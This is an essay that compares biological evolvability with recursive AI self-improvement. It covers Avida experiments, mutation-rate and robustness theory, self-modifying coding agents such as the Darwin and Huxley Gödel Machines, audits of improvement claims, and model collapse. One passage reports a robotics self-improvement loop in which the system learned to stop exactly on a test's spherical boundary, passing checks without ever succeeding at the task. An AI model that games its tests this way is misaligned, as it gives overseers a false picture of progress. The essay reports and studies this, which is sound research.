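It is unclear how often this happens outside the laboratory. In Akst's article *Evolvability, observed*, the biologist Michael Desai, who took no part in the *E. coli* study, says that whether natural populations can select for such differences depends on many things biologists do not understand. *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates* found that short-term fitness largely, but not entirely, predicted long-term success. The eventual winners of generation 500 may therefore be an exception.

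### Old challenges and new ones

The repeat in *Pseudomonas* helped the bacteria return to forms they had taken before. Recursive self-improvement would also require solving problems that no earlier version had encountered. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (2024), Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues tested both abilities in Avida. Avida is a virtual world in which short computer programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for space and processing time.

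They created two environments, each of which sped up programs that performed certain logical operations and slowed down programs suited to the other environment. After about 30,000 generations, they took the most common program in each population and made every version that differed from it by one or two instructions, more than three million in all. They then counted how many of these mutants were perfectly adapted to the other environment.

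| Environment during evolution | Median number of mutants adapted to the other environment |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1 |
| Changing at random about every 30 generations | 16 |
| Alternating about every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| Alternating about every 30 generations | about 45,800 |

Programs from the environment that alternated every 30 generations settled near a boundary between the two ways of living, where one or two changes to a program often switched it from one way to the other. Environments that changed at random had no such effect, because they gave populations no pattern to adapt to.

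In a second set of runs, programs also inherited their mutation rate, which could change slightly from parent to offspring. All populations started with the same rate, but those in the environment that alternated every 30 generations ended up with a rate about 125 times that of populations in the constant environment.

The researchers then moved the evolved programs to an environment that rewarded 127 new tasks. Programs from the runs with a fixed mutation rate all did about equally well, so being close to the old alternative did not help. In the runs where mutation rates had evolved, programs from the alternating environment evolved to perform a median of 42 tasks, compared with 30 for the original ancestor. Giving the evolved mutation rates to programs from the fixed-rate runs reproduced these differences. Adaptability to familiar challenges therefore had a different cause from adaptability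 to new ones. An AI system that gets quicker at a familiar kind of improvement may likewise be no better at finding unfamiliar ones, so a test of self-improvement should include both kinds.

Changing the environment does not reliably make populations more adaptable, and a result from only two environments is weak evidence for a general rule. Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025), in *The variability of evolvability*, simulated 105 pairs of environments, using networks of genes that had to produce target patterns, and examined 15 pairs in detail. The share of offspring that improved on their parents after the environment switched rose over time in only two of the 15. In two others, populations evolved a single genotype that could produce both patterns by responding to its starting conditions, so they no longer needed mutations to switch. In many of the experiments, evolvability did not increase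 by any of the measures. Sometimes adapting to one environment left the population poorly placed to adapt to the other, with nearly all mutations making no difference.

### The cost of a high mutation rate

A higher mutation rate across the whole genome also produces more harmful mutations. In Ferrare and Good's model, strongly harmful mutations directly reduce fitness by an amount equal to the increase in their rate. In one of their simulations, ordinary cells have a rate of 0.0004 harmful mutations per generation. A 300-fold increase would bring that to 0.12, reducing fitness by about 12 per cent. That would cancel nearly all the benefit of one of the winners' main mutations at generation 500, which raised fitness by about 13 per cent in the ancestor.

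High-mutation lineages can still spread because bacteria that do not exchange genes pass on their DNA as a whole. If a faulty repair gene leads to a very beneficial mutation, the two spread together. Wagner notes that this advantage is usually short-lived. Once the population is well adapted, nearly all new mutations are harmful, and selection starts to remove the faulty gene. In Avida, mutation rates likewise fell steeply in constant environments. Mutation rates also have an upper limit, the error threshold, beyond which copying errors accumulate faster than selection can remove them. According to *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, whether selection adjusts mutation rates to suit the circumstances is still under debate.

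The *Pseudomonas* repeat mostly avoids this drawback because it raises the mutation rate only where a change is likely to be useful. But it helps with only one kind of change, and it took a long series of other mutations to produce.

### Robustness and evolvability

A lineage can also reduce the harm from mutations by becoming more robust, which means that more mutations leave its traits unchanged. For a single genotype, robustness limits evolvability. Consider a gene L letters long in which each letter has K possible values. It has (K − 1)L possible single mutations. If a share ρ of them leave the phenotype unchanged, only the rest can produce something new, and each produces at most one new phenotype. The number of new phenotypes within reach of one mutation, ε, therefore has an upper bound:

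ε ≤ (K − 1)L(1 − ρ)

DNA has four letters, so a gene of 100 letters has 300 possible single mutations. At most 30 new phenotypes are one mutation away if robustness is 0.9, and at most three if it is 0.99.

*A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* (Martin, 2026) finds that the bound also applies when one genotype can produce several phenotypes, as when an RNA molecule folds into different shapes. But the trade-off need not hold for a phenotype as a whole, because a robust phenotype usually has many genotypes that produce it. If 1,000 genotypes produce it and each has at most 30 new phenotypes nearby, up to 30,000 new phenotypes are within reach of at least one of those genotypes. A population can spread across these genotypes through harmless mutations, and different members will then be close to different new phenotypes.

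*Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* found this positive relation between robustness and evolvability in biomorphs, the branching figures drawn by a program the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote. In Martin's models, the relation was never clearly negative, but it wasn't always clearly positive. Robustness helps a population that has the time and numbers to explore, but not a single copy that has to change in one step.

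Wagner describes an experiment in which robustness helped a real protein evolve. His group put a yellow fluorescent protein through four rounds of mutation, keeping only the brightest fifth of the cells in some populations and applying weak selection or none in others. They then selected all the populations for green fluorescence. The populations that had been under strong selection for yellow evolved it faster and further. They had acquired mutations that helped the protein fold correctly, which made it brighter and allowed it to tolerate later mutations that would otherwise have ruined it.

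### Dead ends

Selection can also favour a mutation that prevents all further improvement. Ferrare and Good calculate that this happens when the mutation's immediate benefit is more than about 0.4 times the fittest individuals' lead over the average. If the fittest are 5 per cent fitter than average, a benefit of about 2 per cent is enough. A large population can therefore get stuck after a short-term gain, even if it can tolerate a short-term loss of fitness that leads to later gains.

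Dead ends can be hard to recognise in advance. In *Idiosyncratic evolvability among single-point ribosomal mutants towards multi-aminoglycoside resistance*, Sánchez-Maroto, Devin and colleagues (2025) studied five *E. coli* mutants, each resistant to the antibiotic streptomycin through a different change to the same gene. They exposed each mutant to four related antibiotics, at doses high enough that the original strain produced no resistant mutants. Many of the five could evolve resistance to a second drug, but in 5 of the 20 combinations of mutant and drug, no resistance appeared.

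A mutant's initial tolerance of the second drug did not predict whether it was a dead end. With only 20 combinations, the test could have missed a moderate relationship, and it did not examine how fast the mutants grew without drugs. "Dead end" is also relative, since the worst mutant had about as little ability to evolve resistance as the original strain, which streptomycin would have killed. Still, five bacteria that differed by single changes in one gene had very different prospects of evolving resistance, and an initial resistance test did not reveal those differences. A developer who keeps only the AI version with the best current score likewise risks keeping a dead end. The same rule would have discarded Lenski's eventual winners at generation 500.

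### Is most evolvability a by-product?

Many biologists doubt that selection for evolvability explains much of the evolvability in nature. The biologist interviewed in *Beyond Darwin* suggests that evolvability may be a by-product of selection for physiological adaptability. Bodies must adjust to growth, changes in nutrition and other conditions, and the mechanisms that let them do so also help them produce workable results when a gene changes. The immediate benefit of adjusting to a poor diet, for example, would then be enough to explain why these mechanisms evolved.

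Lehman and Stanley (2013) argue in *Evolvability Is Inevitable* that evolvability can increase without pressure to adapt. More evolvable lineages spread faster through the range of possible forms, even if they wander at random. They are also more likely to reach an unoccupied niche and fill it with their descendants. In the paper's simulations, these two effects raised evolvability even though organisms did not have to outcompete each other.

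*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* takes the *Pseudomonas* experiment as proof that evolvability is more than a by-product. The experiment proves that selection among lineages can build a mechanism for adapting, but not that it commonly does so in nature, where few lineages face such a strict test. The two explanations also overlap, because each mutation that led to the repeat immediately benefited the cell, and selection among lineages determined which series of mutations survived.

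Wagner thinks mutations that improve both fitness and evolvability may be common, and that evolvability can evolve more easily through them than through second-order selection alone. When such a mutation spreads, the gain in evolvability is at least partly a by-product of selection for fitness. But in the fluorescent proteins, more than three-quarters of each mutation's benefit for later adaptation came from robustness rather than brightness, so he argues that the gain in evolvability was not entirely a by-product.

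AI systems could likewise become better at improving their successors without anyone selecting them for it. Companies train models to write code because customers pay for it, and the same skill is useful in AI research. How much models improve at research this way depends on how long it needs the same abilities as customers' tasks. A company that selects models only for performance on customers' tasks has no reason to keep a version that is worse at those tasks but better at research.

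## Do self-modifying AI agents get better at improving themselves?

Programs that revise their own methods predate language models. In the 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that looked for interesting mathematical concepts by following rules of thumb, or heuristics. Its successor, Eurisko, could also revise the heuristics. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) describes these two programs as the closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted, but reports that both eventually "ran out of steam".

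Lenat and John Seely Brown traced much of AM's early success to Lisp, the programming language in which AM stored its concepts. Lisp suits mathematics so well that a small change to a mathematical definition often produced another meaningful one, but a small change to a heuristic usually produced nonsense. In evolutionary terms, AM's genotype–phenotype map produced useful variation in its mathematical concepts but very little in its heuristics. Lenat gave Eurisko a new language in which small changes to heuristics made sense more often, but it also eventually stopped improving.

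Hall sees a more general problem, which is that each structure a program builds gives it more parts to combine and so more possibilities to search. By this reasoning, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. Hall infers that evolution has some way of narrowing the search as organisms become more complex, and that software could perhaps use it too. Today's self-modifying agents narrow the search differently, by having a language model propose changes that a programmer might try.

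### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. For realistic AI systems, nobody can produce such proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced proof with testing. Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that gives the model its instructions and tools. At first the agent can only run commands and view or overwrite whole files. Each round then has five steps:

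1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt a further 140.
5. The system adds the new agent to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

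The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few children. If α is an agent's score, from 0 to 1, and n is its number of working children, its chance of selection is proportional to:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

The system is slightly more likely to pick an agent that solves 30 per cent of the tasks and has no children (a weight of 0.12) than one that solves 50 per cent and has four working children (a weight of 0.10).

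After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. The original agent solved 20 per cent of the same tasks, and the best open-source agent that people had designed solved 51 per cent. On Polyglot, a test that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The edits that led to these gains were the kind a programmer might make, such as letting the agent view part of a file, try again after producing an empty solution, or make several attempts and have a model choose the best. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

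Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed. These are the percentages of tasks that the best agents solved, with the Polyglot scores based on a sample of 50 tasks:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive; always edits the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

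Removing the archive eliminated nearly all the improvement, because one bad edit then held back every later agent. The archive also let lineages cross fitness valleys. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so discarding every agent that scored below its parent would have ended that lineage.

In the comparison most relevant to recursive self-improvement, the original agent made every edit. The score still rose by 19 points, so nearly two-thirds of the full system's 30-point gain did not require a better editor. The other 11 points may have come from agents getting better at editing. The full system also produced more working offspring, which is a simple form of evolvability. Of its 80 new agents, 41 could still edit code, compared with 26 of 80 when the original agent made the edits.

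Other differences between the two versions could also explain the result. Once the runs diverged, the two versions were editing different programs, and some programs may be easier to edit without breaking them. The full system also cost more than twice as much to run. On Polyglot, the ten-point difference is five tasks out of 50.

The model's weights, o1's role in proposing improvements, the tests, and the rules for choosing parents and keeping agents all stayed fixed. The only part of the improver (φ in Han and colleagues' equations) that an agent could revise was the code it used to carry out edits.

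The value of the edits also depended on the model that ran the agent, much as a mutation's effect depends on an organism's other genes. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same edits produced an even larger gain, raising the score from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent. But the edits that evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini added little more than one point when Zhang and colleagues ran that agent with either Claude model.

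### Choosing parents by their descendants

Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that is better at programming is also better at improving itself, since editing its own code is a programming task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found only weak support for this. For each agent in completed searches, they compared the score used to choose parents with the best score among the agent's descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot.

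Biologists call an ancestor together with all its descendants a clade, a term that the biologist Julian Huxley introduced. Wang and colleagues define an agent's "clade metaproductivity" (CMP) as the expected score of the best agent that the search will eventually find in its clade. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a system that knew this number exactly could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. In practice they estimate it by pooling all the test results in the clade so far:

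CMP(a) ≈ tests passed in a's clade / all tests taken in a's clade

Suppose agent A passes 4 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 60 of 100, while agent B passes 6 of 10 and its descendants pass 40 of 100. B is the better programmer, but combining each agent's results with its descendants' gives an estimate of 64/110 (58 per cent) for A and 46/110 (42 per cent) for B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would therefore be more likely to choose A as the next parent. It chooses partly at random, so that agents with few test results are still sometimes chosen.

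This estimate predicted the best descendant's score much better, with correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. To make the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without that weighting, the estimate's advantage over the Darwin Gödel Machine is much smaller on SWE-bench (0.51 compared with 0.41) but larger on Polyglot (0.87 compared with 0.36). The estimate also adds nothing for a new agent, because its clade contains only itself.

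The Huxley-Gödel Machine also tests agents more efficiently. At each step, it either creates another agent or tests an existing one, rather than giving each new agent a full set of tests. It creates an agent only while the number of agents is no greater than the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, which allows about 55 agents after 800 tests.

The Huxley and Darwin versions started from the same agent, which solved 40 per cent of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, and each used 800 tests. The Huxley version raised the score to 56.7 per cent and the Darwin version to 53.3 per cent, a difference of only two tasks. The difference in computing was clearer. The Huxley version used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin version used 1,231, although some of the reduction came from running edits and tests in parallel. In a larger search over 500 tasks, the Huxley version raised the score from 53.2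 to 61.4 per cent. The resulting agent solved 40.1 per cent of 207 other tasks not used in the search, compared with 34.8 per cent for the original agent.

Selection among bacterial lineages follows the same principle, as in Barnett and colleagues' experiment with *Pseudomonas*. But an adaptable lineage has to survive until its adaptability becomes useful. An archive removes this requirement because it keeps low-scoring agents available no matter how many better ones appear. Lenski's freezer also preserves ancestors, but the bacteria evolving in the flasks cannot use them.

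A clade may be productive because its members inherited a program with more faults that are easy to fix, rather than because they are better at editing. The distinction matters a great deal for recursive self-improvement, though not for finding a good coding agent. Easy faults run out, but a better editor can go on to help with other programs.

### When the evaluator changes too

A fixed test becomes less useful once agents pass nearly all of it, and some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no automatic test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluator improve along with the agents. Its name comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, which holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

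The search runs in stages called epochs. During an epoch, the same AI evaluator grades every new agent. The search also produces rival evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as mathematical proofs that people have graded. When the epoch ends, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on this set. The system then erases the old evaluator's grades because they are not comparable with the new one's.

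For programming, the evaluator was a code reviewer whose grades supplemented the ordinary tests. Iacob and colleagues compared this system with a version of the Huxley method that had no reviewer. Both searches used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, and the researchers then ran the best agents at higher settings too. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on held-out parts of DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks:

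| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra in a standard agent | Agent evolved with a fixed evaluator | Agent evolved with a changing evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8 | 75.0 | 82.1 |
| Medium | 76.8 | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| High | 83.0 | 82.1 | 85.7 |

The two searches were about equally good at first. Then the one with the fixed evaluator stopped finding better agents, while the other kept finding them. Part of the reason may be that the coder and reviewer shared so much code. In the search with the changing evaluator, 83 per cent of the successful edits changed code that both used. This pleiotropy was an advantage because an edit made for one could also help the other.

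The gains from evolution shrank as reasoning effort increased. Compared with the standard agent, the agent from the changing-evaluator search scored 13.3 points higher at low effort, 8.9 at medium and 2.7 at high. The agent from the fixed-evaluator search did slightly worse than the standard one at high effort. This pattern resembles diminishing-returns epistasis. The gains probably shrank because longer reasoning already corrects many of the mistakes that the evolved code prevents.

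Where no automatic test exists, the results depend on the grader. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5 per cent of the papers written by the best Red Queen agent, compared with 21.8 per cent for the fixed-evaluator agent. One reviewer came from the Red Queen search itself, but the other three also accepted more of the Red Queen agent's papers. The strictest accepted 5 per cent of them, compared with 1 per cent of the fixed-evaluator agent's. In mathematics, the best Red Queen agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7 for its proofs, and an agent designed by people averaged 4.07. The Red Queen agent's lead disappeared when the system's own grader was removed from the panel, with scores of 4.03 and 4.08 respectively.

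Co-evolution can also correct a biased evaluator. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates but was somewhat less accurate overall. The researchers could make this correction only because they had noticed the bias and knew who had written each paper.

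### Where self-improvement loops stall

Software engineering suits these systems because running the code shows whether it works. Robots are harder to test. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a review of the evidence for recursive self-improvement, describes a 2026 robotics experiment by Wang. An AI system proposed changes to a robot's skills and kept a change only if it passed replays, paired trials in new scenes and a held-out task. Changes repeatedly passed, but after 123 rounds the robot had never succeeded at the target task.

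One cause was the test for whether the robot had reached an object. The test used a spherical boundary, and the system learned to stop exactly on its surface. More rounds of the same search could not correct this, because the search used the faulty test to choose which changes to keep. People had to make about two repairs to the surrounding software for every skill change the system accepted.

Other self-improvement loops make real progress and then level off. ECG-RSI, a system for interpreting heart recordings, nearly halved its error rate on its own feedback examples in three rounds, from 39.6 to 21.3 per cent. On seven outside tests, it gained an average of 13.07 points in the first round, 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third, when it got worse on three of the tests. If later gains kept shrinking at the slower of these two rates, the total would never exceed 17 points.

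Further rounds can also undo earlier progress. The system DataFoundry performed best after two rounds, and a third lowered its score on finance questions from 66.1 to 58.3. In a benchmark that Chen and colleagues cite, 78 per cent of the searches that continued after reaching their best score ended on a worse attempt. Keeping the best version prevents this loss but does not lead to further improvement.

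Self-modifying agents sometimes keep improving, but mostly at the tasks they practise on. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), an agent decides what to edit by using controlled comparisons between several agents instead of a single failure. Its accuracy on the 60 tasks that guided the search rose 42 points, from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent. It gained 10 and 13 points on two other sets of programming tasks. An agent from a Huxley-style search lost 3.4 points on one of those sets.

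These gains on unfamiliar tasks are still useful, but anyone who judged the loop by its own scores would overestimate its progress by a factor of about three or four. Kumawat and colleagues found a similar gap between familiar and new challenges in their virtual organisms.

### Improving the next model's training

All of the Gödel machines leave the weights of their language models unchanged. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, affects the weights indirectly. In AlphaEvolve, Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. Google used it to improve a matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini. According to DeepMind, the new routine was 23 per cent faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent.

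The overall effect was small because the routine accounted for little of the training time. If nothing else changed, these figures imply that its share was about 5 per cent, so even an instant version could have saved no more than that.

AlphaEvolve helped to train its own successors, since later Gemini models can power later versions of it, but the feedback was weak. If every round shortened training by another 1 per cent, halving the training time would take 69 rounds, and DeepMind estimated that each round would take months. Faster training also does not make the next model better at proposing changes unless Google uses the time saved to train a better model.

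### How to tell whether the improver got better

A score can rise because the improver got better or because the system it is working on became easier to improve. Chen and colleagues give the example of two versions of a system, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver would raise A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. If researchers observe the old improver only on A and the new one only on B, the new one looks eight times as good, even though the two are equally good.

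When a system nears the best possible score, its improver's gains can shrink even if the improver is getting better. The plateaus in ECG-RSI and similar loops therefore do not show that their improvers stopped getting better. Repeating the same kind of run would not resolve this, because each improver would still be working on its own version of the system.

The solution is to test the old and new improvers from identical starting systems with the same resources, as Han and colleagues propose. Kumawat and colleagues did something similar when they transplanted evolved mutation rates into other virtual organisms.

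Few AI researchers have run this test. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, of which 26 claim that the improver itself got better. The 26 studies offer this evidence:

| Comparison | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Old and new improvers, same starting system, equal budgets | 4 |
| Old and new improvers, same starting system, budgets not stated as equal | 3 |
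| Full run with a changing improver against a full run with a fixed one | 7 |
| Some other comparison | 9 |
| None | 3 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine, an older work that Chen and colleagues examined separately, would belong in the third row. Its comparison shows that letting agents edit themselves was useful over a whole run, but not that a late agent would improve the original program more than the original agent could. The Red Queen experiments belong in the fourth row because they hold the evaluator fixed instead of the improver.

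*Hyperagents* (2026) makes the stronger claim that its system "is improving its own ability to improve". The system extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that agents can also edit the part that decides which edits to make. The paper reports that the agents developed ways to measure their own performance and store lessons for later generations. But Chen and colleagues point out that the transfer experiment moved the evolved improver to new tasks together with the evolved agent it had been working on. The agent may therefore account for some or all of the later gains.

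The four studies that used the same starting system and equal budgets provide some evidence that the improvers got better. In the clearest result, from a system called MetaRSI, researchers improved one copy of a system with the original improver and another copy with the updated improver, then tested both on data they had kept sealed. The original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2, nearly 50% more.

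The other results are more mixed. In STOP, an earlier system, a language model revised the program it used to improve other programs. This produced a better improver with GPT-4, but not with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, which suggests that a self-improvement loop may only work with a model above some level of ability. In tests of another system, MASS, an AI judge reported gains, but scores on two tests that ran the code stayed flat. In a fourth system, Sivia, a learned method of updating skills did better than the initial one.

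A fair test can also find no difference. AIDE² compared an improver discovered by an AI system with one designed by people, giving each the same starting point and three runs. They finished at 0.780 and 0.782, and the researchers called the result inconclusive. Matching a human design is an achievement for a machine-made improver, but it doesn't show whether the next one would be better still.

The count of four may be slightly wrong, but it is more reliable than most of the audit's figures because a person classified every study for the comparisons between improvers. An AI assistant did most of the audit's initial classification. When a person independently checked a sample, the two disagreed 177 times, and a third reader sided with the person in 174 of those cases. Chen and colleagues searched only for papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or something close to it, so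 they may have missed good tests under other names.

Even a clear improvement in the improver would not show that progress accelerates, which depends on the returns ratio r. To show acceleration, researchers would have to repeat the test over several generations and find that each new improver beats the last by a growing margin. Two of the studies in the table's second row compared several generations of improver on the same starting system, and both reported that later ones did better. Without equal budgets, though, some of the difference may come from later improvers using more computing power.

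## How do copying errors and noisy tests limit improvement?

Lineages can lose improvements after finding them. Copying errors may destroy a good design faster than selection can preserve it, and a small improvement may disappear by chance before it spreads. In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out a limit set by copying errors while studying how the earliest genetic molecules could have stored information.

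### The error threshold

Suppose that one sequence of L letters is the best, and that it leaves σ copies for every copy that any other sequence leaves. If copying gets each letter wrong with probability u, a whole copy is free of errors with probability (1 − u)^L. Errors almost never turn an inferior sequence back into the best one, so the best sequence persists only if:

σ(1 − u)^L > 1

With σ = 2 and L = 1,000, more than half of the copies must be perfect, so u must stay below 1 − 0.5^(1/1000), which is about 0.0007, or one error in roughly 1,400 letters. When u is small, the condition is close to L < ln σ / u, so a sequence twice as long needs half the error rate. A bigger advantage helps much less, since increasing σ from 2 to 1,000 raises the tolerable error rate only tenfold.

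As the error rate rises, the best sequence becomes rare before it disappears. In this example it makes up 81 per cent of the population at an error rate of 0.0001, 21 per cent at 0.0005 and none at 0.0007. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) stresses that crossing the threshold is different from extinction, because the population continues with inferior sequences.

The threshold also exists only if no mutation is lethal, according to a proof cited in Wilke (2005), *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*. If some are, the dead mutants do not compete, so in a very large population a few copies of the best sequence would always remain. Viruses have many lethal mutations, so Wilke concludes that the threshold has little relevance to them, although a high enough mutation rate can still drive them extinct. Bull and his co-authors add that, as of 2005,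 nobody had demonstrated an error threshold in an experiment.

### Survival of the flattest

The rate of copying errors can also change which strain takes over. Suppose strain A leaves three offspring per generation and strain B leaves two, but harmful mutations ruin 10 per cent of A's offspring and only 2 per cent of B's. A then leaves 2.7 healthy offspring and B leaves 1.96, so A takes over. If the mutation rate rises fivefold, the losses become 50 and 10 per cent, leaving A with 1.5 healthy offspring and B with 1.8, so B takes over. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest" because, if we picture fitness as height, B is on a lower but flatter peak, where mutations do less harm.

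Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives a formula for a bell-shaped peak in d dimensions. The long-run growth rate of a population on the peak, as a fraction of the peak's height, is:

(2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

Here ν is the square of the ratio of the typical mutation's size to the peak's width. In ten dimensions, a population keeps 61 per cent of the peak's height if mutations are a tenth as large as the peak is wide, and 95 per cent if they are a hundredth as large. A peak ten times as broad therefore wins if it is at least 64 per cent as high as the narrower one. In 100 dimensions it needs to be only about 1 per cent as high, because mutations can move a population off the peak in many more directions.

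The effect is well established in simulations. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* describes contests between self-copying programs in the virtual world Avida. The slower but more robust programs won once the mutation rate was high enough. Wilke notes that this happened even in populations of 250. He knew of no clear demonstration in living viruses, but Harris cites a 2007 virus experiment as confirming the prediction.

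### The drift barrier

A finite population can lose a good mutation by chance even if copying is accurate. The one plant with a slightly better root may be the one a cow eats. Biologists call such chance changes in a population's make-up genetic drift, and the biologist Michael Lynch has argued that drift limits how far selection can refine any trait. Lynch (2012), in *The Population-genetic Environment*, places the barrier where the advantage of a further improvement falls below the power of drift. Selection is effective only if:

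s > 1 / (2Nₑ)

The advantage s is the proportional gain in fitness. Nₑ, the effective population size, is the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one. If Nₑ is 10,000, selection has little effect on advantages below 0.005 per cent.

The barrier is gradual. By the standard formula for a mutation's chance of taking over, a mutation with an advantage of 1/(2Nₑ) is about 7.4 (e²) times as likely to take over as an equally harmful one. If harmful mutations of that size arise more than 7.4 times as often as helpful ones, the trait will get worse. The trait stops improving when selection is just strong enough to offset the excess of harmful mutations.

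Lynch's main example is the mutation rate. Lafond, Saravanakumar and colleagues explain in *Reproductive mode and the evolution of mutation rate* that, in asexual organisms, more accurate copying gives an advantage about equal to the number of harmful mutations it prevents per generation. Each improvement in accuracy therefore reduces the advantage of the next. Halving a rate of 0.01 harmful mutations per generation gives an advantage of 0.5 per cent, but halving a rate of 0.00001 gives only 0.0005 per cent, which is below the barrier in a population of 10,000.

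The theory predicts more accurate copying in species with larger populations, and biologists broadly find this. Humans acquire about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ mutations per DNA letter per generation. *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism with an enormous population, acquires about 7.6 × 10⁻¹², roughly 1,600 times fewer. Cells also seem able to copy more accurately than they do. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* reports that populations without a DNA repair system soon evolved lower mutation rates by other means, which is evidence against a purely physical limit on copying accuracy.

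But the correlation between population size and mutation rate may have another cause. According to Lafond and colleagues, a study of 55 vertebrate species found the predicted relation, but Weinstein and Roy attributed it in a 2026 analysis to generation time, which affects both variables. Some species also have mutation rates far from the predicted level. According to *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, the mutation rate of baker's yeast is more than 3,000 times its estimated drift barrier. Drift must limit selection at some point, but other forces may stop mutation rates from falling long before they reach that point.

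### Exact copies and model collapse

Copying an AI model hardly ever introduces errors. For a file of a trillion bits, Eigen's condition with σ = 2 would require an error rate below about seven in ten trillion per bit. Computers avoid this problem by calculating a short number, called a checksum, from both the original and the copy, and copying the file again if the two numbers differ. Developers can also return to an archived original, so a fragile design survives even if most of its successors fail.

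Harris gives another reason why survival of the flattest does not carry over directly from biology to AI. His formula assumes that a mutation is as likely as its reverse, but an AI system that designs its successors does not tend to return to earlier designs in this way.

Errors can still accumulate when each new model is trained on text generated by its predecessor. The new model inherits a sample of what the predecessor could produce, rather than its weights. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) summarises the best-known result, which Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. When they trained models on their predecessors' output for several rounds, the rare parts of the original data disappeared, and then quality declined. Researchers call this model collapse.

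Several researchers have compared model collapse with genetic drift, and *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) proves that in the simplest case the two are the same process. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 uses a certain rare word, and the next model learns from 1,000 sentences sampled at random. The chance that none contains the word is 0.999^1000, or 37 per cent. In that case, a model that only reproduces what it has seen can never use the word, and neither can its successors. The word is lost because the sample is finite, not because anything selects against it.

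*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) found that real networks that generate sequences collapse somewhat more slowly than drift predicts. They give some probability to items missing from their training data, which slows the collapse but also preserves spurious items.

Later work found that the result depends on whether the old data is kept. In the early experiments, each round's output replaced the previous training data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) added each round's output to the real data and all earlier output, and the error levelled off. A simple model shows why. If each round's data replaces the last and adds one unit of squared error, the total after k rounds is k, which grows without limit. If the data accumulates, round k supplies 1/k of it, so its random error is weighted by 1/k and adds only 1/k² to the squared error. The total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 +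 …, which never exceeds 1.65.

Even when error levels off, a model can still be worse than one trained on real data alone. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) shows that, for a fixed total amount of data, some harm generally persists unless the share of synthetic data shrinks towards zero. This may not contradict the more hopeful result, because *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues that researchers have used "model collapse" to mean different things. Error that grows every round would eventually ruin a self-improvement loop, while a fixed loss of quality might be worth accepting in return for much more data. Keeping all the data may also become too expensive, and *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) cites a finding that training on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data leads to slow degradation.

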